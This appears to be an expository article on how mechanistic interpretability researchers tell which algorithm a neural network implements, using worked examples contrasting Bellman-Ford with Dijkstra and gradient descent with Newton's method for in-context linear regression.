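# Identifying which algorithm a neural network implements from its intermediate states

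## What it means to identify a network's algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure usually sets these by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network's answers are mostly right. The engineers then have a system that can sort a list or find a route through a graph, but no description of how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that description by looking for an algorithm, short enough for a person to follow, that explains how a given network gets from input to answer.

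Researchers often try to identify a network's algorithm from its intermediate states, the values it holds between input and answer. They take a textbook algorithm, work out which values it computes along the way, and search the network for them. Finding those values does not prove that the network runs the textbook algorithm, because a different algorithm may compute the same values and reach the same answer. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and that a match with a candidate algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

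### Function, algorithm and trace

A function only pairs inputs with outputs. Sorting is a function that takes [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] to [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and insertion sort and selection sort are two algorithms for it. Insertion sort goes through the list and puts each number into its place among the ones before it, so after one step the list is [2, 5, 4, 3, 1]. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3, 5]. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which uses 30 textbook algorithms to test neural networks, points out that all sorting algorithms have identical outputs and differ only in their intermediate steps. It adds that a small set of input-output pairs may not be enough to identify the algorithm.

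Neural networks can solve the same task using different algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two count to catch duplicates. For each procedure, they set a network's weights by hand and generated 100 variants. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so you can tell almost nothing about which procedure a network uses from its accuracy.

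It is hard to decide when two programs implement the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes, one where every program counts as its own algorithm and one where all programs that compute the same function count as the same algorithm. Anything in between involves judgement. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no single dividing line will suit everybody. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, while Euclid's own version subtracts repeatedly, so it needs several steps for what division does in one. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, but someone programming a processor that can't divide has good reason to tell them apart.

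So anyone who wants to say which algorithm a network runs has to fix a definition first. A workable one adapts what Blass and colleagues call a sequential algorithm, which consists of states, initial states and a transition function. An algorithm then has:

- a starting state computed from the input, $s_0 = I(x)$;
- an update rule that turns each state into the next, $s_{t+1} = U(s_t)$;
- a readout that turns the last state into the answer, $y = R(s_T)$.

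By this definition, the two versions of Euclid are different algorithms because their steps differ. Two programs that always turn the same state into the same next state count as one algorithm, even if one does far more work within a step. If that extra work matters for some purpose, the state has to include it.

An account of the repeated update alone can miss computation that happens in the readout. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, worked out by hand how to encode graph algorithms in a network's weights, and they remark that a surprising amount of computation happens in the final decoding layers.

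*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) uses the word "trace" for the sequence of internal states that an algorithm goes through while computing its output. In practice nobody records every variable in those states. The observation map $O$ picks out the variables that an observer can see, so the trace on input $x$ is the sequence $O(s_0), O(s_1), \dots, O(s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. The trace therefore depends on the observer's choices as well as on the algorithm. For insertion sort, Veličković and colleagues record the backward scan for the right slot as a single step instead of many small ones, because the networks they test can examine every position at once.

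Two algorithms are trace-equivalent, for a given observation map and set of inputs, when their traces agree at every step on every input in the set. If the observer sees only the list, insertion sort and selection sort are trace-equivalent on lists that are already in order, since both leave such a list unchanged at every step. On [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], their traces differ at the first step.

### Identifiability

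In statistics, a model is "identifiable" if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to explanations of networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. The paper divides an explanation into the "what" (the algorithm) and the "where" (the place in the network that carries it out), either of which can fail to be unique.

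A claim about which algorithm a network runs should state the candidate algorithms, the inputs and the allowed tests. An algorithm is identifiable relative to these if the tests can rule out every rival candidate. This requires a separating test for each rival, meaning an input, a measurement or an intervention for which the two algorithms would give different results. Looking at [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] after one step separates the two sorting methods, but looking at the final list doesn't, because both methods produce the same one. Adding a candidate can make an identifiable algorithm unidentifiable, and allowing a new kind of test can make it identifiable again. A bare claim that a network "runs insertion sort" leaves out the candidates, inputs and tests, so a reader can't tell which alternatives were considered.

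### The networks and the tools

A network's intermediate states are called activations, and they are vectors (lists of numbers). An embedding is the vector that represents one piece of the input, such as a word or a node of a graph, when it enters the network. The network outputs a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

A graph neural network keeps a vector $h_i$ at each node $i$ of a graph and updates it in rounds. In each round, a node receives a message from every neighbour, which the network computes from the vectors of the two nodes and from whatever the edge between them carries, such as its length. The node pools the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as taking the maximum or the sum. It then combines the result with its own vector:

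$$h_i' = f_r\Big(h_i,\ \max_{j}\, f_m(h_j, h_i, e_{ji})\Big)$$

Here $e_{ji}$ describes the edge, and training determines the functions $f_m$ and $f_r$, which are the same at every node.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens such as words or numbers. For each token, a layer computes attention weights for the other tokens and updates the token's vector with a mixture of theirs in those proportions. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. According to Saldyt and Kambhampati, a graph neural network that uses attention passes information only along the graph's edges, while a transformer acts as if every token had an edge to every other.

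The layers of an ordinary transformer all have different weights. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times in one forward pass (one run from input to answer). Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, write each loop as $h^{t+1} = F(h^t, e)$, where $e$ is the embedded input, with a simple readout after the last loop. This has the same form as the definition of an algorithm above, so it is natural to assume that one loop is one step of the algorithm.

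Researchers examine a network's intermediate states with two basic tools, probes and activation patching. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's activations. If it succeeds on inputs it did not see in training, the activations contain information about that variable. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that this does not mean the network uses the information. To test whether it does, they use activation patching. They run the network on one input and save its activations, then run it on a slightly different input and overwrite some activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards the first input's answer, the overwritten activations influence the answer. Their score is near 1 when the patch restores the first input's answer and near 0 when it has no effect. In an interchange intervention,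 researchers also compare the outcome with what the same swap does in a candidate algorithm.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Adding four numbers, $a + b + c + d$, is enough to show the difficulties. One algorithm adds from the left, computing $a+b$, then $a+b+c$, then the total. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, it gets 4, then 8, then 10. Another adds in pairs, computing $a+b$ and $c+d$ in one step and the total in the next. For the same list, it gets 4 and 6, then 10. Suppose a network always gets the total right, and we want to know which way it adds.

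Identification can fail in four ways, one of which is that researchers observe only some of the variables. If they look only for $a+b$ and the total, they learn nothing about the order, since both algorithms compute those two values. They would need to look for the 8 or the 6. The same problem arises with Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra, two textbook shortest-path algorithms, when an observer sees only their distance estimates.

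The choice of inputs can make the two algorithms just as hard to tell apart. Suppose the third number is 0 in every test list. Then $a+b+c$ equals $a+b$, and $c+d$ equals $d$, which is one of the inputs, so every value that one algorithm computes is also available in the other. More lists of this kind won't help, but a single list with a nonzero third number might.

The step matching is the assumed pairing of the network's layers or loops with the algorithm's steps. Adding from the left takes three steps and adding in pairs takes two, but having three layers doesn't show that a network adds from the left. It could add in pairs and let its last layer pass the total along unchanged. It could also add from the left and do the last two additions within one layer, in which case the 8 never appears between layers. Trained networks do vary in how much they compute per loop. Zhang and colleagues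 trained looped transformers to compute running products along a sequence, and the models solved between about half a position and four positions per loop, depending on how many loops training had given them for the length. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) saw the pace vary within a single model whose task was to follow a path through a graph. Its intermediate answers moved mainly one node per loop on one path and mainly two on another.

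The last difficulty is deciding what counts as finding a value. Activations don't come with labels, so researchers need an alignment map, a function that maps parts of the activations to variables of the algorithm. A probe raises the same issue, because it too translates activations into variables. Suppose the network adds in pairs but also keeps a copy of the four inputs. A probe can read $a+b$ and $c$ and add them. It then outputs $a+b+c$ with perfect accuracy, although the network never computed that number. Restricting the probe to linear functions does not prevent this, because addition is linear.

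Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any function that loses no information, then any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. A perfect match under an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

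Philosophers have met the same problem in asking what physical systems compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a rock that passes through four temperatures as it warms in the morning sun. If the first and third are labelled "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock has carried out the computation 0101, like a NOT gate (a device that flips a bit) with its output wired back to its input. Most people would like to avoid this conclusion, and the usual remedies restrict the labelling. One remedy requires that the next state would still follow if somebody put the system into the earlier state under other conditions. The rock fails this requirement because it cools in the evening. Patching applies a similar requirement to networks by changing a state and checking whether the right consequence follows.

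### Why it matters which algorithm it is

Many users would care which algorithm a network implements only if the choice could affect its answers. Two algorithms can agree on every input researchers check and still differ on others, partly because a network has a limited number of layers. With three steps each, for example, adding from the left can sum four numbers, while adding in pairs can sum eight. Both methods are correct on lists of four, but on lists of eight, adding from the left omits half the numbers.

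Li and colleagues trained language models to give the arrangement of three or five objects after each of 100 reshuffles. A model could combine the reshuffles one at a time, in order, or it could combine neighbouring reshuffles, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. After five layers, probes should find the correct arrangement at about 5 of the 100 positions if the model uses the first method, and at about 32 if it uses the second, whose reach doubles with every layer. In the trained models, the number of positions grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the probes found no sign of the one-at-a-time method.

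That ruled out one candidate and left two. Some models only combined the reshuffles hierarchically. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (its parity), then used a hierarchical method for the rest. Sometimes two models fell into different groups even though they differed only in the order of their training data. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm, and that the exact mechanism is probably messier.

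Even so, the distinction affects how the models perform on longer sequences. Both kinds were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, and then their accuracy fell steeply. The purely hierarchical models were generally more accurate on longer sequences, and they began getting the parity and the arrangement wrong at the same length. The other kind still got the parity right at somewhat greater lengths than the arrangement.

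## Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra: when distance estimates coincide

The shortest-path problem is to find the shortest route from one node of a graph, the source, to every other node, when each edge has a weight such as a distance or cost. Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra both keep an estimate of each node's distance from the source and lower it until it is correct. A test can tell them apart only if it uses a graph and a step at which their estimates differ, or some other value that only one of the algorithms uses.

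### How the algorithms work

Write $d(v)$ for the estimate at node $v$ and $w(u,v)$ for the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$. At the start, the source $s$ has the estimate 0 and every other node has ∞, because the algorithm has no route to it yet. Both algorithms lower the estimates by relaxing edges. To relax the edge from $u$ to $v$, an algorithm checks whether going through $u$ gives a shorter route to $v$:

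$$d(v) \leftarrow \min\big(d(v),\ d(u) + w(u,v)\big)$$

If the estimate falls, the algorithm also stores $u$ as the predecessor of $v$. At the end, following these pointers from any node back to the source gives the route. An estimate is never below the true distance, as *Randomized Speedup of the Bellman-Ford Algorithm* (2011) points out, so estimates start too high and come down. Xhonneux, Deac and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, write out both algorithms with the same starting values and the same relaxation rule. Only the loop around the rule differs, which determines when each edge is relaxed.

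Bellman-Ford relaxes every edge in every round. In the synchronous version, all the updates in a round use the estimates from the round before:

$$d_{t+1}(v) = \min\Big(d_t(v),\ \min_{u \to v}\big[d_t(u) + w(u,v)\big]\Big)$$

The algorithm stops when a round changes nothing. According to *Breaking the Bellman-Ford Shortest-Path Bound* (2024), it needs at most $n-1$ rounds on a graph with $n$ nodes if the graph has no negative cycle (a loop whose weights add up to less than zero, so each trip round it shortens the route).

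Dijkstra handles one node at a time and needs weights that are zero or more. Its state has three parts in the description that Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, give: the estimates, a current node, and a record of the nodes that the algorithm has already visited, or settled. The source is the first current node. One step then goes as follows:

1. Relax all the edges out of the current node.
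2. Find the unsettled node with the smallest estimate.
3. Settle that node and make it the current node.

Once Dijkstra settles a node, the node's distance estimate is final. Any shorter route would have to pass through an unsettled node that is at least as far from the source, and the rest of that route can't reduce the total distance without a negative edge.

Breadth-first search ignores weights and counts edges. It reaches the source's neighbours first, then their neighbours, and so on outwards in layers.

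After $t$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, the distance estimate $d(v)$ is the length of the shortest route to $v$ that uses at most $t$ edges. After $t$ steps of Dijkstra, it is the length of the shortest route to $v$ on which every node before $v$ is among the first $t$ settled. The two estimates coincide whenever the shortest routes allowed under these two limits have the same length.

After the same number of steps, Bellman-Ford's estimate for a node is never higher than Dijkstra's. Both algorithms start from the same values, and each round of Bellman-Ford relaxes every edge, including those that Dijkstra relaxes in that step.

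### Graphs on which the estimates coincide

On a chain s→a→b→c with weights 2, 5 and 1, Bellman-Ford relaxes all three edges in round 1, but only s has a finite estimate, so only a's estimate changes, to 2. In round 2 b gets 7, and in round 3 c gets 8. Dijkstra relaxes one edge per step and produces the same estimates in the same order, because the nearest unsettled node is always the next one along the chain. The two algorithms are therefore trace-equivalent for distance estimates and predecessor pointers on chains of any length with any positive weights.

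Looking for Dijkstra's record of settled nodes doesn't distinguish the two algorithms on a chain either, because after every step the settled nodes are exactly the nodes with finite estimates. A probe trained on chains could therefore predict perfectly which nodes are settled, even if the network runs Bellman-Ford and keeps no such record.

When every edge has weight 1, both Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra correspond to versions of breadth-first search. After $t$ rounds of Bellman-Ford, every node within $t$ edges of the source has its distance in edges as its estimate, and the rest still have ∞. Each round therefore adds one layer, as in a parallel breadth-first search. Dutta and colleagues describe breadth-first search as Dijkstra with unit weights, which is also correct, because the textbook version takes one node at a time from a queue, as Dijkstra does.

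Suppose the source s has edges to a and b, a has an edge to c, and b has an edge to d, all of weight 1. Bellman-Ford gives c and d the estimate 2 in the same round. Dijkstra gives it to c in step 2 and to d in step 3 (or the reverse, depending on how it breaks the tie between a and b). Both algorithms work outwards in order of distance on this graph, so if that is all you know about a neural network's behaviour, you can't tell which one it implements.

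### One number that tells them apart

The estimates differ on the graph with the following five edges: s→a (weight 1), s→b (weight 4), a→b (weight 2), a→c (weight 6), and b→c (weight 1).

| Step | Bellman-Ford: a, b, c | Dijkstra relaxes the edges of | Dijkstra: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞, ∞, ∞ | – | ∞, ∞, ∞ |
| 1 | 1, 4, ∞ | s | 1, 4, ∞ |
| 2 | 1, 3, **5** | a | 1, 3, **7** |
| 3 | 1, 3, 4 | b | 1, 3, 4 |

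In round 2, Bellman-Ford adds 1 to b's round 1 estimate of 4 to get 5 for c. Dijkstra has not used b's edges yet, because a is nearer the source. Its only route to c so far goes through a, which gives 1 + 6 = 7. The two algorithms' estimates differ here because Bellman-Ford updates nodes using provisional estimates, while Dijkstra waits until an estimate is final. This happens whenever a provisional estimate gives a shorter route than any Dijkstra has tried.

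This difference is easy to miss because the estimates for a and b agree at every step, and those for all nodes agree at steps 1 and 3. Eleven of the twelve estimates in each column agree, so a network that ran Dijkstra would match Bellman-Ford's estimates 92% of the time on this graph, and a high average score from a probe would hide the one estimate that differs. The predecessor pointers also differ at step 2, where c points to b under Bellman-Ford and to a under Dijkstra.

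Finding a 5 for c would rule out Dijkstra, assuming that one step of the network is one step of the algorithm. It would not prove that the network runs Bellman-Ford, because other algorithms can also produce a 5. *The EDGE Language* (2024) derives Dijkstra from Bellman-Ford by a series of small changes. One intermediate algorithm, the Shortest Paths Faster Algorithm, keeps a queue of nodes and relaxes the edges of one node per step, but it may take any node in the queue instead of the nearest. If it takes b before a, then c is 5 after step 2, just as in Bellman-Ford. The two algorithms still differ in their estimate for b at that step, which is 4 in the Shortest Paths Faster Algorithm and 3 in Bellman-Ford.

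Bellman-Ford comes in more than one version. Many programs overwrite the estimates as they go, so a new value can travel along several edges within a round. If such a program takes the five edges in the order listed above, it has all the correct distances after one round. A claim about Bellman-Ford's trace therefore has to specify the version. The synchronous version is the natural choice for networks that update all nodes at once.

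### Other separating tests

How soon Dijkstra finds a node's distance depends on how many nodes are closer to the source, while for Bellman-Ford it depends on how many edges the shortest path has. For example, a source s might have edges to five dead ends at distances 1 to 5 and an edge of weight 10 to z, which has an edge of weight 1 to y. Bellman-Ford finds y's distance, 11, in two rounds. Dijkstra settles s and all five dead ends before z, so y stays at ∞ until step 7. Adding more dead ends closer than z would delay Dijkstra further but not Bellman-Ford.

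However, some close relatives of Dijkstra can fix nodes earlier. *Removing Sequential Bottleneck of Dijkstra's Algorithm for the Shortest Path Problem* (2018) presents a variant that also fixes a node as soon as all its incoming edges come from fixed nodes. Since z's only incoming edge is from s, this variant could fix z right after relaxing the edges of s. An early answer at y therefore rules out standard Dijkstra, but not every variant that someone might reasonably call Dijkstra.

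The same graph shows why Dijkstra needs its record of settled nodes. Dijkstra's estimates stay the same from step 1 to step 6, and then y drops from ∞ to 11. An update rule that used only the graph and the estimates could not produce this, because the same estimates would always lead to the same next estimates. It would either change y at once or leave it at ∞ forever. Synchronous Bellman-Ford uses such a rule, so if a network's estimates stop changing for a round and later change again, the estimates alone show that it is not running synchronous Bellman-Ford.

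Failing to find a record is weaker evidence, because a variant of Dijkstra could work without one. The variant would always pick the nearest node with an edge that would improve some estimate. It would make the same changes as Dijkstra in the same order, but skip the steps that change no estimate.

Another test compares a graph with a reweighted copy of itself. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, describe a trick that assigns an arbitrary number $h(v)$ to each node and changes the weights to

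$$\hat w(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

The added numbers cancel along any route, except at its two ends, so all routes between the same two nodes get longer or shorter by the same amount. Bellman-Ford therefore makes the same choices in every round and stores the same pointers. Mirjanić and colleagues use this to produce many graphs with equivalent Bellman-Ford runs.

Adding a number to the weight of every edge into a node and subtracting it from every edge out of that node can change Dijkstra's run, because it can change which node is nearest to the source. Suppose a graph has edges s→a with weight 1, s→b with weight 2, a→c with weight 5, and b→c with weight 3. Dijkstra processes a before b, so its distance estimate for c goes ∞, 6, 5. Adding 2 to the weight of s→a and subtracting 2 from the weight of a→c keeps both routes to c the same length but makes b nearer than a, so Dijkstra's estimate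 for c goes ∞, 5, 5. Bellman-Ford's estimate goes ∞, 5, 5 on both graphs. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number would not help distinguish the algorithms, since it changes no choices in either one.

Dijkstra can give a wrong answer when an edge has negative weight. In a graph with edges s→a of weight 2, s→b of weight 3, b→a of weight −2, and a→c of weight 1, Dijkstra starts from s, settles a at 2, and gives c the estimate 3. It later reaches b and finds a route to a of length 1. If it never reopens a settled node, c stays at 3. Bellman-Ford lowers a to 1 in round 2 and c to the correct distance of 2 in round 3. A version of Dijkstra that returns a to the unsettled nodes also ends with 2 for c.

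This test is less useful on trained networks than in theory. A network that outputs 3 might be running Dijkstra, or it might fail on negative weights because its training data had none. Mirjanić and colleagues found that networks trained on Bellman-Ford had trouble with values outside their training range. An output of 2 is more informative because it rules out the version of Dijkstra that never reopens a node.

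Researchers can also distinguish the two algorithms by changing an estimate during a run. In the graph with five edges, the estimates for a, b and c after step 3 are 1, 3 and 4. If researchers then set b to 0, Bellman-Ford relaxes b→c again in the next round and lowers c to 1. Dijkstra has already used b's edges and does not return to them, so c stays at 4. If they instead set b to 10, Bellman-Ford uses a's estimate to bring it back to 3 in the next round, while Dijkstra leaves it at 10.

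If you set b to 0 after step 1, c ends up at 1 under both algorithms, because Dijkstra has not yet used b's edges. Changing estimates at random steps will therefore give a mixture of informative and uninformative results, so the experimenter has to work out beforehand which nodes Dijkstra would have settled.

### What a network's design rules in or out

Some networks have architectures that favour one algorithm. The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning* explains that Bellman-Ford closely fits a graph neural network. Each node's vector can hold its distance estimate, each message can add an edge weight, and pooling can select the smallest resulting distance. Networks often pool with a maximum, but negating the values before and after pooling gives the minimum that Bellman-Ford needs. Each node needs information only from its neighbours, so one round of messages is enough for one round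 of Bellman-Ford.

At each step, Dijkstra has to find the smallest estimate among all unsettled nodes, wherever they are in the graph. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of computation in which nodes can exchange messages of any size, but only with their neighbours. In such a network, information from a node six edges away takes at least six rounds to arrive. The network therefore can't complete a Dijkstra step in every round on graphs of arbitrary size, though it could still run Dijkstra by spending many rounds on each step.

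The number of rounds also limits which algorithm a network can be implementing. If a network has ten rounds and gets the distances right on a graph where the farthest node has sixty others nearer to the source, it can't be settling one node per round, as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

But many of the networks that researchers have studied are not restricted to the graph's own edges. In the CLRS benchmark, Veličković and colleagues connect every node to every other by default, with a flag on each connection to mark whether it is a real edge. Every node can therefore receive the smallest estimate among all unsettled nodes in one round. Dutta and colleagues constructed a transformer with at most two layers that runs Dijkstra by writing out its steps in sequence, and it picks the nearest unsettled node with a single attention operation. Their construction proves that suitable weights exist, but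 it doesn't show that training would find them. The design of these two kinds of network doesn't rule out either Bellman-Ford or Dijkstra.

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of the benchmark in which messages travel only along real edges, and kept Dijkstra as one of the tasks. The best network, trained only on final answers, got 99.6% of the predecessor pointers right on random graphs with 16 nodes. These pointers only describe the shortest paths, which Bellman-Ford also finds, so the score doesn't show that the network runs Dijkstra. Bellman-Ford would be the easier way to compute them in this design, because each node receives messages only from its neighbours.

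### What the CLRS traces record

The CLRS benchmark includes execution traces, which Veličković and colleagues call hints. A network can train on these as well as on the final answers, so it matters which variables they contain. For Bellman-Ford, the hints are each node's predecessor pointer, its distance estimate, and a flag for whether that estimate is still ∞. For Dijkstra, the benchmark's code also records the pointer and the distance, and adds three variables for the order in which the algorithm processes the nodes.

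| Hint | Breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford | Dijkstra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor pointer | yes | yes | yes |
| Distance estimate | no | yes | yes |
| Whether the algorithm has reached the node | yes | yes | no |
| Whether the node is settled | no | no | yes |
| Whether the node is in the queue | no | no | yes |
| Which node is current | no | no | yes |

Dijkstra's hints don't include a separate flag for reached nodes, but a node that is settled or in the queue must have been reached, so Dijkstra's hints contain everything in Bellman-Ford's. Both algorithms have distances and pointers, so researchers who look for these variables in a network can only tell the algorithms apart by the values at particular steps. The settled flag and the current node are better targets, as long as the test graphs are not chains.

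On the same graph, Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search flag the same nodes as reached at every step, whatever the weights are, because both first reach a node in round $t$ exactly when the route with the fewest edges from the source has $t$ edges. A network that tracks this flag perfectly might therefore not be using the weights.

Xhonneux and colleagues made their own dataset with much the same split. Their Dijkstra traces include whether a node has left the queue, and the network has to predict which node leaves next. On graphs with 100 nodes, one of their networks had an error rate of 0.34 for the next node but only 0.06 for the predecessor pointers. So a network can get most predecessor pointers right while often departing from the node order that distinguishes Dijkstra from Bellman-Ford.

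Veličković and colleagues draw the benchmark's edge weights at random between 0 and 1, so no training graph has a negative edge and networks are not trained to handle one correctly. The length of the hint sequence also determines how many rounds a network runs for. A network trained on Dijkstra's traces therefore runs for longer than one trained on Bellman-Ford's, and its total running time is no evidence about which algorithm it implements. The round in which each estimate reaches its final value is more useful for identifying the algorithm.

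Text traces for language models contain less of the algorithm's state. To save space, *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* prints only the variable that becomes the final answer, which for shortest paths is the list of predecessor pointers. It omits the distances, the settled flags and the current node. It still prints a line for each step that leaves the list unchanged, so Dijkstra's pauses remain visible.

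Leaving out the distances doesn't make it harder to tell the two algorithms apart. Suppose that the weights are not negative, that the steps match one to one, and that both algorithms have the same pointer from $v$ to $u$ after some step. Dijkstra's estimate for $v$ is then the true distance of $u$ plus the weight of the edge. Bellman-Ford's estimate can't be lower, because it also came through $u$, and Bellman-Ford's estimate for $u$ was never below the true distance. It can't be higher either, because Bellman-Ford's estimates are never higher than Dijkstra's after the same number of steps. So if the distances differ anywhere, the pointers differ too.

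## Gradient descent and Newton's method: the same estimates at different speeds

Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra give different distance estimates on some graphs, so we can tell them apart by choosing such a graph. Gradient descent and Newton's method, two ways of fitting a linear formula to data, are harder to tell apart. From suitable starting values, gradient descent produces all the estimates that Newton's method does, but takes more steps to reach them. The two methods therefore differ mainly in speed, which helps to identify a network's algorithm only if we know how many steps one layer can perform.

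The networks in this debate do in-context learning. Their input contains examples of a task, and they handle a new case without changing their weights. In linear regression, the input is a list of pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ followed by a new $x$. Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for a hidden coefficient vector $w$ that changes from one input to the next. The network has to predict $w^\top x$. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) set up the version that most later work uses, with $d = 20$ and every $x_i$ and $w$ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

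### One method's values inside the other's

Let $X$ be the matrix with the $x_i$ as rows, $y$ the vector of outputs, and $S = X^\top X$. The best-fitting coefficients $w^*$ satisfy $Sw^* = X^\top y$. Statisticians call this solution ordinary least squares. If several coefficient vectors fit equally well, statisticians usually take the shortest.

Gradient descent starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, with step size $\alpha$:

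$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \alpha\,(X^\top y - S w_k)$$

Newton's method, in the form that matters here, builds up the inverse of $S$ in a matrix $M$ and uses it to estimate the coefficients:

$$M_0 = \alpha I, \qquad M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad \text{estimate} = M_k X^\top y$$

We can compare the two methods by the error that remains after $k$ steps, $w^* - w_k$. For gradient descent, subtracting the update from $w^*$ gives $w^* - w_{k+1} = (I - \alpha S)(w^* - w_k)$. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, so after $k$ steps the error is $(I - \alpha S)^k w^*$.

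For Newton's method, multiplying out the update gives

$$I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2$$

Each Newton iteration squares the matrix $I - M_k S$, which starts as $I - \alpha S$, so after $k$ iterations it is $(I - \alpha S)^{2^k}$. The estimate $M_k X^\top y$ equals $M_k S w^*$, so its error is $(I - \alpha S)^{2^k} w^*$. Gradient descent has exactly this error after $2^k$ steps, so its estimate at that point is the same as Newton's after $k$ iterations.

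With a single coefficient and $\alpha S = 0.1$, the numbers are:

| Newton iteration | Share of the error remaining | Gradient-descent step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.430 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 16 |

Suppose researchers read an estimate from each layer of a network and find these five values in order. If they can match layers to steps however they like, the network fits both methods perfectly.

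The reverse doesn't hold, because gradient descent's third step leaves 0.729 of the error, a value that this Newton run skips. A different $\alpha$ would let Newton's method reach 0.729, so a test needs more than one coefficient. With several coefficients, $S$ usually stretches some directions more than others, and then no single $\alpha$ makes Newton's method match a third gradient step in all of them. Finding that third-step estimate in a layer would therefore be evidence against Newton's method.

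The exact equality also depends on the starting matrix. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments are the main evidence for Newton's method, starts from $M_0 = \alpha S$ instead of $\alpha I$. The error is then $(I - \alpha S^2)^{2^k} w^*$, which is what gradient descent would leave if it minimised the squared length of $X^\top y - Sw$ rather than the usual squared error.

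With $\alpha = 0.5$, starting from $\alpha S$ leaves 50% of the error in a direction that $S$ multiplies by 1 and 99.5% in a direction that it multiplies by 0.1. For any fixed step size and number of steps, if ordinary gradient descent leaves 50% in the first direction, it leaves at most 95% in the second. So the values themselves could distinguish the two methods in this version, given precise enough measurements.

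### Early experiments, 2022 to 2023

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) compares the predictions of trained transformers with those of several candidate algorithms, including averaging the nearest examples, a single step of gradient descent, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) and ordinary least squares. On problems with eight coefficients, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with ordinary least squares. With fewer than eight examples, when many coefficient vectors fit, its predictions matched those of the shortest one. With noise added to the outputs, its predictions best matched ridge regression with the ideal penalty for that amount of noise.

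The noiseless results show which answer the transformer reaches, but not how it gets there. Gradient descent started from zero and Newton's method both converge to the ordinary least squares solution, and to the shortest one when several vectors fit the data.

Akyürek and colleagues also varied the number of layers. One-layer models most resembled a single step of gradient descent, though not very closely. Models with two to four layers most resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more most resembled ordinary least squares. They interpret this as a change of algorithm, but the models could also be using one iterative method that gets closer to convergence with more layers, because gradient descent stopped early gives results similar to ridge regression. Both underfit the directions in which the examples vary least.

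von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made the case for gradient descent more directly. They worked out weights with which one layer of linear attention performs exactly one gradient step. (Linear attention omits softmax, the formula that turns attention scores into proportions.) Such a layer never writes down $w$. It subtracts from each $y_i$ the part that the step has explained, and it updates the prediction for the new $x$ in the same way.

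When they trained a single layer of this kind, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from the training data. They acknowledge that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights. After a correction for scale, a layer using the average of the trained and hand-built weights worked as well as a layer using either set.

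Deeper models didn't fit so neatly. Networks with several layers generally beat the same number of plain gradient steps. von Oswald and colleagues could match two-layer and five-layer networks with a variant that they named GD++, which also changes the example inputs at every step:

$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_i$$

This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, so that a single step size suits all directions better.

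Fu and colleagues then studied a standard 12-layer transformer with softmax. They trained a new readout for each layer to get a prediction from it, then found how many steps of Newton's method or gradient descent produced errors most similar to that layer's. Layer 4 was closest to Newton's method after 5 iterations, layer 5 after 8, and layer 7 after 14, or roughly three more iterations per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth.

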